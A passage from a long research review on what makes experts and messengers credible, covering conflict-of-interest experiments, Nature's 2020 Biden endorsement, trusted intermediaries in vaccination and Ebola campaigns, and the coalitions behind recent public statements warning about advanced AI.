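| University and Kellogg's, none described | 4.45 |
| University and Kellogg's, one safeguard (average) | 4.89 |
| University and Kellogg's, all three | 5.01 |

One safeguard closed about a third of the gap, which is more than a reader would expect from the title. Adding a second or third had no significant further effect. Open data was the least effective safeguard in the first experiment and the most effective in the second, while the advisory board helped only in the first. With fewer than 70 people in each group, these differences could easily be chance.

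The experiments may also have underestimated the effect of the safeguards, because even the comparison group read that the partners were setting up a procedure to reduce conflicts of interest. The researchers varied only whether participants also read a description of that procedure.

### Who controls the results

Barrios and colleagues compared many kinds of tie in one survey of economists and the US public. Participants read the main finding of an invented article, for example that access to abortion raises women's lifetime earnings, and rated how much they believed it. They then learned of a randomly chosen conflict of interest and said how it affected their trust. Conflicts reduced trust by 28% on average, and by more among the public than among economists.

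| What people learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company supplying the data could review the results | −52% |
| The author had received $1 million in consulting fees | −44% |
| The author had received $10,000 in consulting fees | −37% |
| The data were private and the result suited their owner | −27% |
| The author's politics matched the result | −17% |
| The data were public | +4% |
| The company supplying the data had waived its right to review | +12% |

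The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary reading, because the researchers told participants that the survey was about conflicts of interest and then asked directly about each one. This draws even more attention to the tie than Kesselheim's design did. The comparisons between ties are more useful. A hundredfold increase in the fee lowered trust in the author by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues infer that readers worry less about authors selling their conclusions than about authors sincerely coming to favour whoever pays them. Alternatively, readers may react to the word "fee" and largely ignore the amount.

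The right to review results reduced trust more than any fee did, and for good reason. Suppose a company that sells a rival product funds ten studies of the furniture restorer's solvent and publishes only those that call it dangerous. Each study is 95% reliable. If the solvent is dangerous, at least one study will almost certainly find this. If it is safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one study will wrongly call it dangerous. A restorer who starts 30% confident that the solvent is dangerous, and who knows how the company operates, should be only 52% confident after seeing a published study. A single independent study of the same quality would make him 89% confident. Every scientist in this example is honest, so hiring more trustworthy ones would not help. The company would have to give up its control over what they publish.

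Disclosing a conflict of interest does not repair this kind of damage, because disclosure is meant to let readers discount the work, and they do. In some settings, however, it can improve the advice itself. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, told a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that having to disclose a conflict reduces bias in medicine, where the professional norm is to put patients first. In her view, this happens only where such a norm exists.

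Disclosure protects researchers who have no conflicts only if readers believe it. Only 2% of the economists in Barrios and colleagues' survey thought academic economists disclosed their conflicts properly. Readers who suspect hidden ties will trust every researcher a little less, including those who have none.

### Technology companies and research on AI

Scholars who study technology companies find it especially hard to avoid ties to them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that the companies generate and control the data researchers need and provide much of the funding. Science's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) reports an analysis of social media studies in major interdisciplinary journals. In nearly a third of the studies, the authors failed to disclose industry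 ties, such as company funding or earlier papers written with company employees.

Researchers with these ties can lose access to evidence as well as credibility. In *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms*, a Tech Policy Press commentary on company grants for mental health research, researchers report that some bereaved families blame technology companies for a relative's death and refuse to talk to any scientist who takes the companies' money.

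No published experiment seems to vary a technology company's sponsorship of AI research while keeping the findings the same. Research on food and medicine suggests that sponsorship would lower trust, but not by how much. The nearest evidence is about the companies themselves. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to grade descriptions of invented AI companies. Each description combined five features, and the analysis used each person's grades for 27 companies.

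A company with the least favourable version of every feature got a grade of about 2.9. Fully explaining how its technology worked added 1.8 points, and partially explaining it added 0.9. Having a vision of how the technology would benefit society and using customers' feedback added 1.5. Following national or international standards instead of the company's own added about half a point. Building technology that could handle more difficult conditions added only 0.1.

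Of the qualities by which people judge experts, signs of honesty and goodwill mattered more to people than competence, perhaps because they assumed that the technology would work. But they were only told that the company provided an explanation and never saw one, and a real explanation might confuse or alarm them. Outside standards had a modest effect, similar to that of the safeguards in the Kellogg's experiments. The study did not test whether people would believe a company that described itself in these terms.

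### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, criticizing Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans online for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot of the article, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups read that *Nature* was one of the world's most prestigious scientific journals. The table shows the effect of the endorsement in standard deviations.

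| | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Humans are causing climate change | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

*Nature*'s endorsement of Biden sharply reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal and barely raised Biden supporters' trust. It did not detectably change opinions of how the two candidates would handle the pandemic or use scientific advice.

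The endorsement also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered everyone links to articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s articles, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The Delta variant was spreading quickly at the time, so people had a personal reason to want this information.

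The last row of the table is less discouraging. Before answering, participants read a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Zhang reminded the endorsement group that the journal had backed Biden. Trump supporters in that group trusted *Nature* much less, but they were about as likely as other Trump supporters to accept human-caused climate change and to believe that at least 90% of climate scientists agree on it. Most people had probably already made up their minds about the climate, but the result fits Wingen and colleagues' experiments, in which lowering trust in scientists did not change people's intentions. In Zhang's experiment, distrust did the most harm when people could choose whether to listen to the journal.

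Zhang acknowledges that the experiment shows how the endorsement could affect people who learned of it but does not measure its effect on the country. Most Americans may never have heard of it, and the study did not test whether the effects lasted. The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election* describes a separate study of the 2020 endorsements that also found lower trust in science, especially among conservatives. People with less trust in that study said they were less likely to follow advice such as wearing masks, though the link may not be causal.

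### Scientists who argue for a policy

Scientists apparently lose much less credibility when they support a policy. In a 2017 experiment that Zhang cites, John Kotcher and colleagues showed Americans one of several statements from an invented climate scientist, ranging from plain information to a call for a specific policy. The scientist lost credibility when he called for more nuclear power plants but not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. None of the statements affected trust in climate scientists as a group.

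Zhang explains the contrast with a scale of advocacy proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner, on which asking people to vote a certain way is stronger advocacy than recommending a policy. The nuclear result doesn't fit this well, since both of the scientist's proposals were specific policies. A simpler explanation is that many people disliked nuclear power and thought less of someone who recommended it. If so, scientists risk their credibility when they support anything their listeners oppose, such as a presidential candidate whom nearly half of voters are against.

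Political posts on social media seem closer to endorsements than to policy advice. In *Politicized Scientists*, the economists Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg had Americans rate invented academics whose posts ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. The neutral academics were the most credible. Stronger posts on either side reduced credibility more, particularly among people with opposing politics.

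Many Germans apparently wanted politicians to use scientific advice without scientists becoming politicians themselves. In the surveys reported in *An anchor in troubled times*, the share who thought political decisions should be based on science rose from 56% in September 2019, when the question was about climate change, to 81% in April 2020, when it was about COVID-19. More people also came to agree that it is "not up to scientists to get involved in politics".

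### Suspicion of motive and dislike of a rival group

A commercial or political tie can reduce an expert's credibility. Listeners may suspect that the expert has a reason to mislead them, or they may dislike the group the expert seems to belong to. Company money mainly makes people of all political views suspect the expert's motives. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2023 survey in which Republicans and Democrats were equally distrustful of research by industry. When an expert endorses a candidate, by contrast, the loss of trust is almost entirely among people who support the other side.

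Zhang found that, among Trump supporters, *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden did more damage to the journal's reputation for being well informed than to its reputation for being unbiased. This suggests that they did more than question its motives, since doubts about motives alone should have hurt its reputation for being unbiased more. They may have concluded that a journal that preferred Biden had poor judgement, or their dislike of his supporters may have affected everything they thought about it. They also had a lower opinion of its impartiality to begin with, so that opinion had less room to fall.

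Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely reacted two to three times as strongly as those who were sure there had been one. This suggests that they learned something new about the journal and were not just responding to a reminder of the other side. They could have learned about its motives, judgement or loyalties.

When listeners suspect that an expert has a motive to mislead them, the best remedy is to remove the motive or the expert's ability to act on it. A company can publish the data, give up its right to review results, and pay for tests by people it does not choose. The evidence suggests that each step recovers only part of the lost trust, at least when people merely read about it. An expert can also gain credibility by reporting something that hurts the sponsor, and some listeners may find technology executives' warnings about AI more credible for this reason.

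None of this would help much with someone who dislikes the expert's side. A Trump supporter who can download *Nature*'s data still knows that the journal backed Biden. Scientific institutions can avoid the problem by staying out of elections, though no experiment here tested whether doing so wins back lost trust. They can also find speakers from the listener's side or publish joint statements by experts with different politics, but neither step removes a conflict of interest.

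Commercial and political ties may both reduce trust in research funded by technology companies. Kimin Eom, a researcher quoted in ANU Reporter's *Big funding, big doubts* (2024), expects trust in company-funded research to divide along party lines when the company is involved in politics. An AI researcher whose funder has taken a political side would then need to show some listeners that the funder did not control the findings, and have someone else present the findings to other listeners.

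## Whether trusted intermediaries persuade better than experts

Changing who delivers a message helps only if people respond to who is speaking. Few trials have tested this cleanly, because most also change the message, the setting or the help offered. The cleanest test is Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024), *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*. The researchers recruited 2,893 Black and White American men without a college education who had not yet had that season's flu vaccine. Each man watched a short video in which an actor recommended the vaccine, and the researchers randomly varied the speaker.

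### A white coat or a plain shirt

Black men make up less than 3% of American doctors, so Alsan and Eichmeyer tested whether laypeople could deliver a flu vaccine message in their place. Five Black actors each recorded the same 40-second script as a doctor, in a white coat and stethoscope, and as a layperson, in a white short-sleeved shirt. The speaker said that the CDC recommends the flu vaccine for nearly everyone, that it halves the chance of catching flu, and that he gets it every year to protect his family and community. Only Black participants saw the lay version, so the trial didn't test how White men would respond to a layperson.

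The researchers also tried to make doctors more persuasive to Black men, either by using Black doctors instead of White ones or by having White doctors add that the medical community may sometimes have broken people's trust. The table shows how each change affected Black participants' ratings of how likely they were to get vaccinated.

| Change | Rating of the speaker (standard deviations) | Likelihood of flu vaccination (points out of 100) | Likelihood of COVID-19 vaccination (points out of 100) |
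|---|---|---|---|
| Black layperson instead of Black doctor | −0.54 | +1.9 (not significant) | +8.8 |
| Black doctor instead of White doctor | +0.18 | +2.6 (not significant) | +3.5 (not significant) |
| White doctor who admits past failures instead of one who does not | +0.10 (not significant) | +2.7 (not significant) | +5.4 (borderline) |

The men thought the layperson less qualified than the doctor and trusted his medical advice less. Yet those who watched the layperson remembered slightly more of what he said, and put their chance of taking a COVID-19 vaccine at 52 out of 100, compared with 43 for those who watched the doctor. Oddly, although the video was about flu, the two groups barely differed in their intention to get a flu vaccine. At least two weeks later, however, men who had watched the layperson were 15 percentage points (39%) more likely to say that they or someone in their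 household had since had a flu vaccine.

The flu result is weaker than the COVID-19 result. Many participants did not answer the follow-up survey, and although similar shares dropped out of each group, the men who stayed may have been unusual. Their reports of their own vaccinations may also be unreliable. About 15% said they had used the researchers' coupon for a free flu vaccine, but pharmacies recorded fewer than 1% of the coupons as redeemed. Alsan and Eichmeyer think pharmacists billed insurers instead, and their conclusions hold when they treat everyone with conflicting records as unvaccinated. The COVID-19 result comes from the first survey, which 89% of the men who reached the video completed, but it measures intentions towards a vaccine that hardly anyone could get yet.

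Laypeople had the most effect on men who had never had a flu vaccine, who made up about a quarter of the sample. Their intentions to take the flu and COVID-19 vaccines were 47% and 49% higher, respectively, after watching a layperson than after watching a doctor. Men who had gotten a flu vaccine within the past two years responded instead to a doctor of their own race or one who admitted past failures. Each group was small, so these percentages are rough. But the pattern supports the common advice more directly than any of the experiments on consensus messages, because the most reluctant men responded most to hearing from a layperson instead of a doctor.

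Why they did so is less clear. Alsan and Eichmeyer suggest that some people see doctors as working for insurers or drug companies, and one participant complained of the "medical industry using mind games". That would be a reason to doubt a doctor's honesty that does not apply to a layperson. They also suggest that doctors make some people anxious or seem too socially distant. The layperson's video did not raise participants' opinion of the vaccine's safety, so they were probably not persuaded by a new belief about side effects.

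The trial had no group without a video, so, as with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, we cannot tell whether the layperson's shirt made the message more persuasive or the expert's coat made it less so. The layperson looked like someone the men might know but was a stranger, so the trial also leaves open whether someone they already trusted would persuade them better than an expert.

### Home visits in West Java

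In an Indonesian trial, people whom the audience already trusted were no better at persuading adults to get vaccinated than volunteer health workers or ordinary villagers. *Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy using Local Ambassadors* (Islam, Kusnadi and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,254 adults in 279 villages who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine by mid-2022. Depending on the village, the person who visited them at home was a volunteer health worker, an ordinary villager, or the person participants had most often named as respected, trusted and credible. All the visitors gave the same information in two half-hour conversations a week apart. The researchers checked vaccinations against official cards.

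| Visitor | Participants who got a visit | Vaccinated | Registered for a vaccine only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health worker | 91% | 3.8% | 9.2% |
| Villager whom participants had nominated | 81% | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary villager | 75% | 3.7% | 7.7% |

Participants thought the nominated villagers explained the vaccines better than the other visitors, but were no more likely to get vaccinated afterwards. In the American trial, the speaker whom people rated lower persuaded them more. An agency that asks people whom they would like to hear from therefore does not learn who will change their behavior.

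With so few people getting vaccinated, the trial could have missed a useful difference. The margin of error on the comparison between health workers and ordinary villagers was about three percentage points, so health workers might have raised vaccination from 3.7% to nearly 7%. The trial also came late, after Indonesia had been offering vaccines for a year and a half and more than 70% of the target population had taken one. Sixty percent of the participants rejected the idea of getting vaccinated for cash. Every village received visits, so it is unclear whether the visits had any effect. The share of people who gave fear of side effects as their main reason for refusing fell from 25% to 12%, but the share who cited a doctor's advice rose from 8% to 19%, so some may just have switched to a reason that was harder to argue with.

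The Indonesian trial is consistent with the American one. Its health workers were neighbours who help run village clinics for little or no money, and most had no medical training. Black American men may have been put off by a speaker who seemed to represent the medical profession, but nobody in the Indonesian trial would have given that impression. Together, the results suggest that replacing an outsider with an insider may help, but that which insider an agency picks matters less.

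### Ebola canvassers in Liberia

Governments usually turn to intermediaries during a crisis, when much else is changing. In June 2014 Liberia's health ministry began sending staff door to door to explain Ebola, and residents met them with disbelief and violence. In a later survey, 38% of people in Monrovia, the capital, said they had thought in July that Ebola was a lie to bring in foreign money. The ministry then recruited volunteers to visit homes in their own communities after a day or two of training.

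For *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings*, Tsai, Morse and Blair (2020) surveyed residents of Monrovia that December. About 40% said a government canvasser had visited them. These residents were 9 percentage points more likely to trust the ministry than others in the same communities, 10 points less likely to have attended a banned gathering, and 26 points more likely to support burial by government workers, which went against local custom.

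The researchers did not assign the visits at random. Canvassers tried to reach every home and missed some, but people who trusted the government in December were no more likely than others to get a visit over the next three months. This makes it less likely that canvassers mostly reached people who already agreed with them. But the study compares a visit with no visit, so it does not isolate the effect of who was speaking. By the time the volunteers took over, far more people had seen someone die of Ebola, so the ministry's own staff might have had a better reception too. As a rough comparison, people visited by charities knew more about Ebola but were not much more likely to comply with the rules or trust the government.

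The volunteers had to earn people's trust. Only 30% of the people they visited had known them before, and some residents insulted them or threw stones. To residents, a volunteer in a ministry T-shirt looked like someone making money from the epidemic. Volunteers told the researchers that they overcame this suspicion by letting neighbours see that they still wore the same slippers and had bought nothing new. Some wrote their phone numbers on walls or took residents to see where they lived, so that anyone they misled could find them. Tsai compared them to "guarantors for a loan" in MIT's *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic*.

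O'Neill likewise trusts her sock shop because it is easy to find and punish. This also helps explain how volunteers who mostly repeated the ministry's message could add anything to it, since people who have to face their neighbours have a strong motive not to pass on a lie. However, the evidence for this explanation comes from about 80 interviews, mostly with people who had taken part in the outreach, and they may not know why residents came to believe them.

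### Pharmacists in Los Angeles barbershops

*A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 319 Black men with high blood pressure who were regular customers at 52 barbershops in Los Angeles. In some shops, barbers encouraged them to meet a pharmacist who came to the shop and prescribed drugs. In the others, barbers encouraged them to see a doctor and live more healthily. After six months, systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, had fallen by 27.0 points in the first group and 9.3 in the second.

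Barbers encouraged customers in both groups, so the pharmacists made the difference. In the shops they visited, the share of men taking blood-pressure drugs rose from 55% to 100%, compared with a rise from 53% to 63% in the other shops. In an earlier trial, barbers alone checked customers' blood pressure and sent those with high readings to a doctor, which lowered pressure by only 2.5 points more than handing out pamphlets did. In the shops that pharmacists visited, researchers had also trained the barbers to measure blood pressure, but barbers did so in only 6 of the 28 shops.

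The barbers may still have made the pharmacists more effective. Loyal customers came in about every two weeks, and the men met a pharmacist seven times on average. Pharmacists working in ordinary clinics had lowered blood pressure by about 7 points in comparable men, a third of the drop in this trial. Part of that gap may be due to better drugs, and the trial had no group that met the same pharmacists outside a barbershop. But the gap suggests that an intermediary can be most useful by bringing people to an expert, without having to persuade them of anything medical.

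### Republican politicians and Indonesian celebrities

Kahan advises finding a speaker who shares the audience's values, and several researchers have tried this with American Republicans. Sophia Pink, James Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, studied 1,480 Republicans who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse the vaccine reported intentions to get vaccinated that were 7.0% higher than those who saw Democratic politicians endorse it, and 5.7% higher than those who saw neither endorsement. The study isolates the effect of the politicians' party fairly well, but it does not compare politicians of either party with doctors.

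Bradley Larsen, Marc Hetherington and colleagues (2023) measured vaccinations instead of intentions in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*. In October 2021 they ran a 27-second YouTube advertisement, in which Donald Trump recommended the vaccines, in about a thousand randomly chosen counties. They estimate that it led to roughly 100,000 extra vaccinations, at about a dollar each. The researchers ran no advertisement in the other counties, so the trial shows that theirs worked but not how much of the effect was due to Trump. The advertisement also reached places where few people had been vaccinated and many supported him. In Baxter-King and colleagues' experiment, which included Democrats, a Trump endorsement had backfired.

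Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) compared politicians with experts in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*. They attributed a correction to Republicans, Democrats or scientists, and found that it worked best when it came from Republicans. This may reflect more than shared values, because a Republican who affirms climate science is making a statement against interest. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising*, by Matthew Goldberg, Abel Gustafson and colleagues (2021), tested a month of online videos with speakers chosen to appeal to conservatives. Afterward, Republicans in two congressional districts were several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans. The researchers did not show the same videos with other speakers, so the study can't separate the effect of the speakers from that of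 the message.

Celebrities help a message spread. In *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (2023), Vivi Alatas, Arun Chandrasekhar and colleagues arranged for Indonesian celebrities to post about vaccination on Twitter. Users were about 70% more likely to like or pass on a message with a celebrity's name on it than a similar message without one. They passed on messages that cited a medical source about a quarter less often. The comparison isolates the effect of the celebrity's name, but sharing a post is not the same as getting a child vaccinated, and the study compared celebrities with ordinary users, not doctors.

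### The polio boycott in northern Nigeria

Trusted intermediaries can also lead people away from good advice. In July 2003 Datti Ahmed, a physician who led the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, claimed that the polio vaccine contained substances that would make girls infertile, and called for vaccination to stop. Five northern states suspended it, according to *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013). Four resumed within a few months, but Kano did not resume for about a year. Polio cases in Nigeria rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006. The virus spread to countries that had been free of it, and the international polio programme spent over $500 million responding to the outbreaks.

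Parents had grounds to distrust the polio campaign. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) describes how Pfizer tested a new antibiotic on children in Kano during a 1996 meningitis epidemic. Five of the 100 children who took it died, as did six of the 100 who took the standard drug, so the deaths do not show that the new drug was worse. But families said that nobody had asked for their informed consent, and a Nigerian government panel called the trial illegal. Pfizer denied putting any child at risk. Parents also wondered why strangers were bringing free polio vaccine to their doors when local clinics lacked basic medicines.

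Some of the boycott's leaders were both experts and trusted, so it doesn't fit the usual picture of distrusted experts and trusted laypeople. Ahmed was a doctor, and Haruna Kaita, who reported finding traces of oestrogen in the vaccine, was dean of a pharmacy faculty. The polio programme replied that the traces came from impure water used in the test and would have been harmless anyway. Some leaders may also have had other motives. Kano's new governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, owed his election partly to Ahmed's council and gained from making trouble for the president, a Christian from the south. Parents who knew these men as doctors, neighbours and fellow Muslims had no easy way to tell that they were wrong.

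The federal government twice appointed committees to confirm that the vaccine was safe, and Ahmed's council rejected both because it had not chosen their members. The dispute eased only after the government let state and religious representatives watch tests abroad. Kano's delegates approved a vaccine from a company in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. Meanwhile, David Heymann of the World Health Organization (WHO) had bypassed the federal government and spoken directly to Shekarau, who eventually had his daughter vaccinated in public. The Sultan of Sokoto, the region's highest Muslim leader, declared the vaccine safe in March 2004 and led vaccination drives.

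The delegates had now done some checking, unlike an intermediary who only repeats a claim. The tests may also have given politicians a way to back down without embarrassment. Both explanations suggest that an agency gets more from leaders who have had the chance to say no than from leaders who are asked to read out a result.

*From Intense Rejection to Advocacy* (Nasir, Aliyu and colleagues, 2014) describes a later and more systematic effort. From 2010, a team made up mainly of Muslim scientists approached imams from 85 high-risk districts through traditional rulers and trained them in ten weekly sessions. The team gave the imams 13 sermons on health to adopt or rewrite. Each imam who preached on Fridays was then meant to brief at least five others.

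Nigeria reported 384 cases of wild polio in 2009 and 21 in 2010, but 62 in 2011 and 122 in 2012. Nasir and colleagues, who ran the programme, call the imams' influence enormous, but they concede that the programme's effect is hard to separate from that of the government's renewed commitment. Most of the fall in cases also came by the end of the year in which the team was formed, which is early for its training to have been the main cause. Trusted leaders also can't make up for a weak health service. *Religious leaders' perspectives on childhood immunization in Bauchi State, Nigeria* reports that only 22.5% of young children in that northern state had received all their scheduled vaccines in 2024.

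### Garbled messages and paid messengers

Well-meaning people can also distort a message as they pass it on. Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier tested how this happens in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015). They gave people articles about triclosan, a disputed antibacterial chemical, and had each person describe the chemical to the next in chains of ten. The descriptions became shorter and less accurate, and people adjusted them to fit their existing views of the risk.

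In the Nigerian programme, information passed from the trainers to a Friday imam, then to another imam, and then to parents. If each person passed on a particular point correctly nine times in ten, it would reach parents intact about 73% of the time. A warning that a solvent is dangerous in a closed room could reach the furniture restorer as a warning that it is always dangerous, or as advice to open a window and carry on. Alsan and Eichmeyer's actors read from a script, so their trial does not test this risk of distortion. The Indonesian visitors left a pamphlet, which is a cheap way to guard against it.

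Intermediaries can lose their advantage as soon as people think someone has recruited them. Residents feared unidentified strangers, so the Liberian volunteers needed a badge or T-shirt before people would listen to them, but the same T-shirt made them look paid. In Nigeria, the polio programme offered well-paid jobs that southerners controlled, which added to northerners' resentment, and Ahmed dismissed test results from "interested parties like UNICEF". Online creators who take money to post about AI may face similar suspicion, and they cannot answer it as a volunteer can, by showing that they have gained nothing.

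People who vouch for an agency also risk their own standing. In the model, one firm endorsement of something false roughly halves a listener's estimate of an expert's honesty. The same mistake by the trusted layperson, whom the listener expects to be wrong a quarter of the time, lowers the estimate of that person's honesty only from 0.95 to 0.83. But a pastor also risks his relationships with people he will see every Sunday. An agency that asks for his help should tell him what it doesn't know, and should not expect him to defend advice that later turns out to be wrong.

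### When an intermediary is needed

In the model, the trusted layperson from the earlier table multiplies the restorer's odds by 2.7. An expert who is right 95% of the time multiplies them by more, as long as the restorer thinks she is more than about 67% likely to be honest. Below that, he would learn more from the layperson, provided that the layperson has judged the matter for himself. The exact threshold depends on the numbers assumed for the layperson, but an expert's knowledge makes up for a fair amount of doubt about her honesty. Most audiences broadly trust doctors and scientists, so there is no need to replace them with intermediaries; Czech doctors, for example, influenced such an audience with three charts and no intermediary.

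An agency has the best reason to use an intermediary when people refuse to hear its own staff. Liberia's ministry was in that position by the summer of 2014, and people would have turned away even better leaflets. The men in Los Angeles were not hostile to pharmacists, but they seldom saw one. In cases like theirs, the intermediary mainly needs regular contact with people, and the expert can do the rest of the work.

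Intermediaries also seem useful when advice conflicts with custom or group loyalty. A doctor can explain why a body is infectious but has no standing to say whether a family may give up a traditional burial. In *Communication strategies to promote vaccination behaviours in sub-Saharan Africa*, West, Hurst and colleagues (2023) recommend that medical experts explain how vaccines work and that community or religious leaders show that vaccination fits local values. They suggest pairing the two where possible. This is practitioners' advice, not a trial result, and several contributors work for Johnson & Johnson, which makes vaccines. But the barbershop trial, which had the largest effect of any described here, did pair a medical expert with a trusted member of the community.

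An expert is enough when people have already accepted similar advice. The men who had recently had a flu vaccine did not need a layperson, and responded to a doctor who was more like them or more candid. Plain evidence can be enough when people can follow it and will listen long enough, as the conspiracy believers did with Costello and colleagues' chatbot. An agency that still has its audience's attention loses time by looking for an intermediary, and can do harm if it chooses badly.

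Sometimes no speaker is likely to make much difference. By mid-2022, the unvaccinated villagers in West Java had already heard about the vaccines from officials, health workers, the police and the army, and fewer than 4% changed their minds after two visits from a neighbour. Islam and colleagues think governments may have to consider requiring vaccination when few of the people still unvaccinated will be persuaded by anyone.

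## Who has carried warnings about AI to the public, and what the tests show

In 2023 the most prominent warnings about advanced AI came from AI researchers and the heads of AI companies. By 2026 campaigners had recruited teachers' unions, evangelical leaders, a bereaved mother and YouTube presenters to deliver the warnings. The campaigners gave reasons for each change, but they have tested messages far more often than they have tested messengers.

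### From AI researchers to political opponents

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the prize-winning researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The statement gave no argument, so readers could judge it only by who had signed it.

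Other experts soon contradicted it. That July, BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, circulated a letter. Fortune (2023) reported that its signers strongly disagreed with the doomsday predictions of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. AI researchers also had no consensus like the 97% agreement among climate scientists. In a 2023 survey cited by Kestin and Soares, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Their median estimate was 5% and their average was 16%. A 5% chance of such an outcome is alarming, but hard to turn into a consensus message. The survey predates three years of rapid progress, so researchers may think differently now.

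The Future of Life Institute then organized two broader statements.

| Statement | What it asked for | Some of the signers |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | AI researchers; heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | AI researchers, Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice |
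| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, including human control, protection for children and legal liability for companies | American Federation of Teachers, Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, Bannon, Ralph Nader, AI researchers |

Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, thought the public and most decision-makers oversimplified the debate by seeing people as either for AI or against it. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he wrote that a key goal of the 2025 statement was to show that people concerned about AI safety disagree about where to take it. His co-founder Anthony Aguirre gave another reason for the statement in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026): "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is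 OK."

Given Aguirre's reason, an evangelical leader who signs is vouching for his church's view on whether it wants superintelligence, which the statement defines as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. He cannot judge whether engineers could control it, but the statement made public support a separate condition.

The organizers still relied on expert authority. Tegmark said in the press release that 95% of Americans were against a race to superintelligence and that experts wanted it banned. The institute's poll found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The 95% apparently includes everyone who did not support the present lack of regulation, a much weaker position than opposing a race. A sceptic who checked the number would have reason to discount his claim about experts too.

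An engineer who risks trouble at work by signing a warning about AI gives better evidence of honesty than an actor who has nothing to lose by signing. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 statement, which opposed what their employers were trying to build. Tegmark invited employees who feared "blowback" to promise to sign if five or ten colleagues did too.

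### Unions, churches and parents

In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans to agree on what became the Pro-Human AI Declaration. They did not know who else was coming until they walked in. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives, and that 94% of those present approved even the least popular principle.

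Nine years earlier, the Future of Life Institute had drawn up a set of AI principles with support from Musk, Altman and other industry leaders. This time it invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". At earlier events she had seen corporate interests dominate "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities". Aguirre added that former colleagues now ran companies that were racing each other and putting shareholders ahead of safety.

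Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted allies because she thought lawmakers would take more notice of several unions, religious groups and political opponents pressing them together on child safety than of her union acting alone. Her reason, like Javorsky's, was about power, and neither of them claimed that a union leader would persuade people about superintelligence better than a computer scientist could.

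The unions and churches have firsthand knowledge relevant to some of the principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Teachers, for example, see what chatbots do to their pupils. Because unions and evangelical churches want different things, their agreement is also hard to attribute to a shared interest. But the declaration repeats the 2025 demand to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. On this demand, most of these groups presumably rely on the same few scientists, so a listener who distrusts those scientists learns little more about the danger from hearing that a hundred organizations believed them.

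The institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that the principles are popular with Americans of all political views. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The poll measured support for the principles, so it cannot show whether the signers persuaded anyone.

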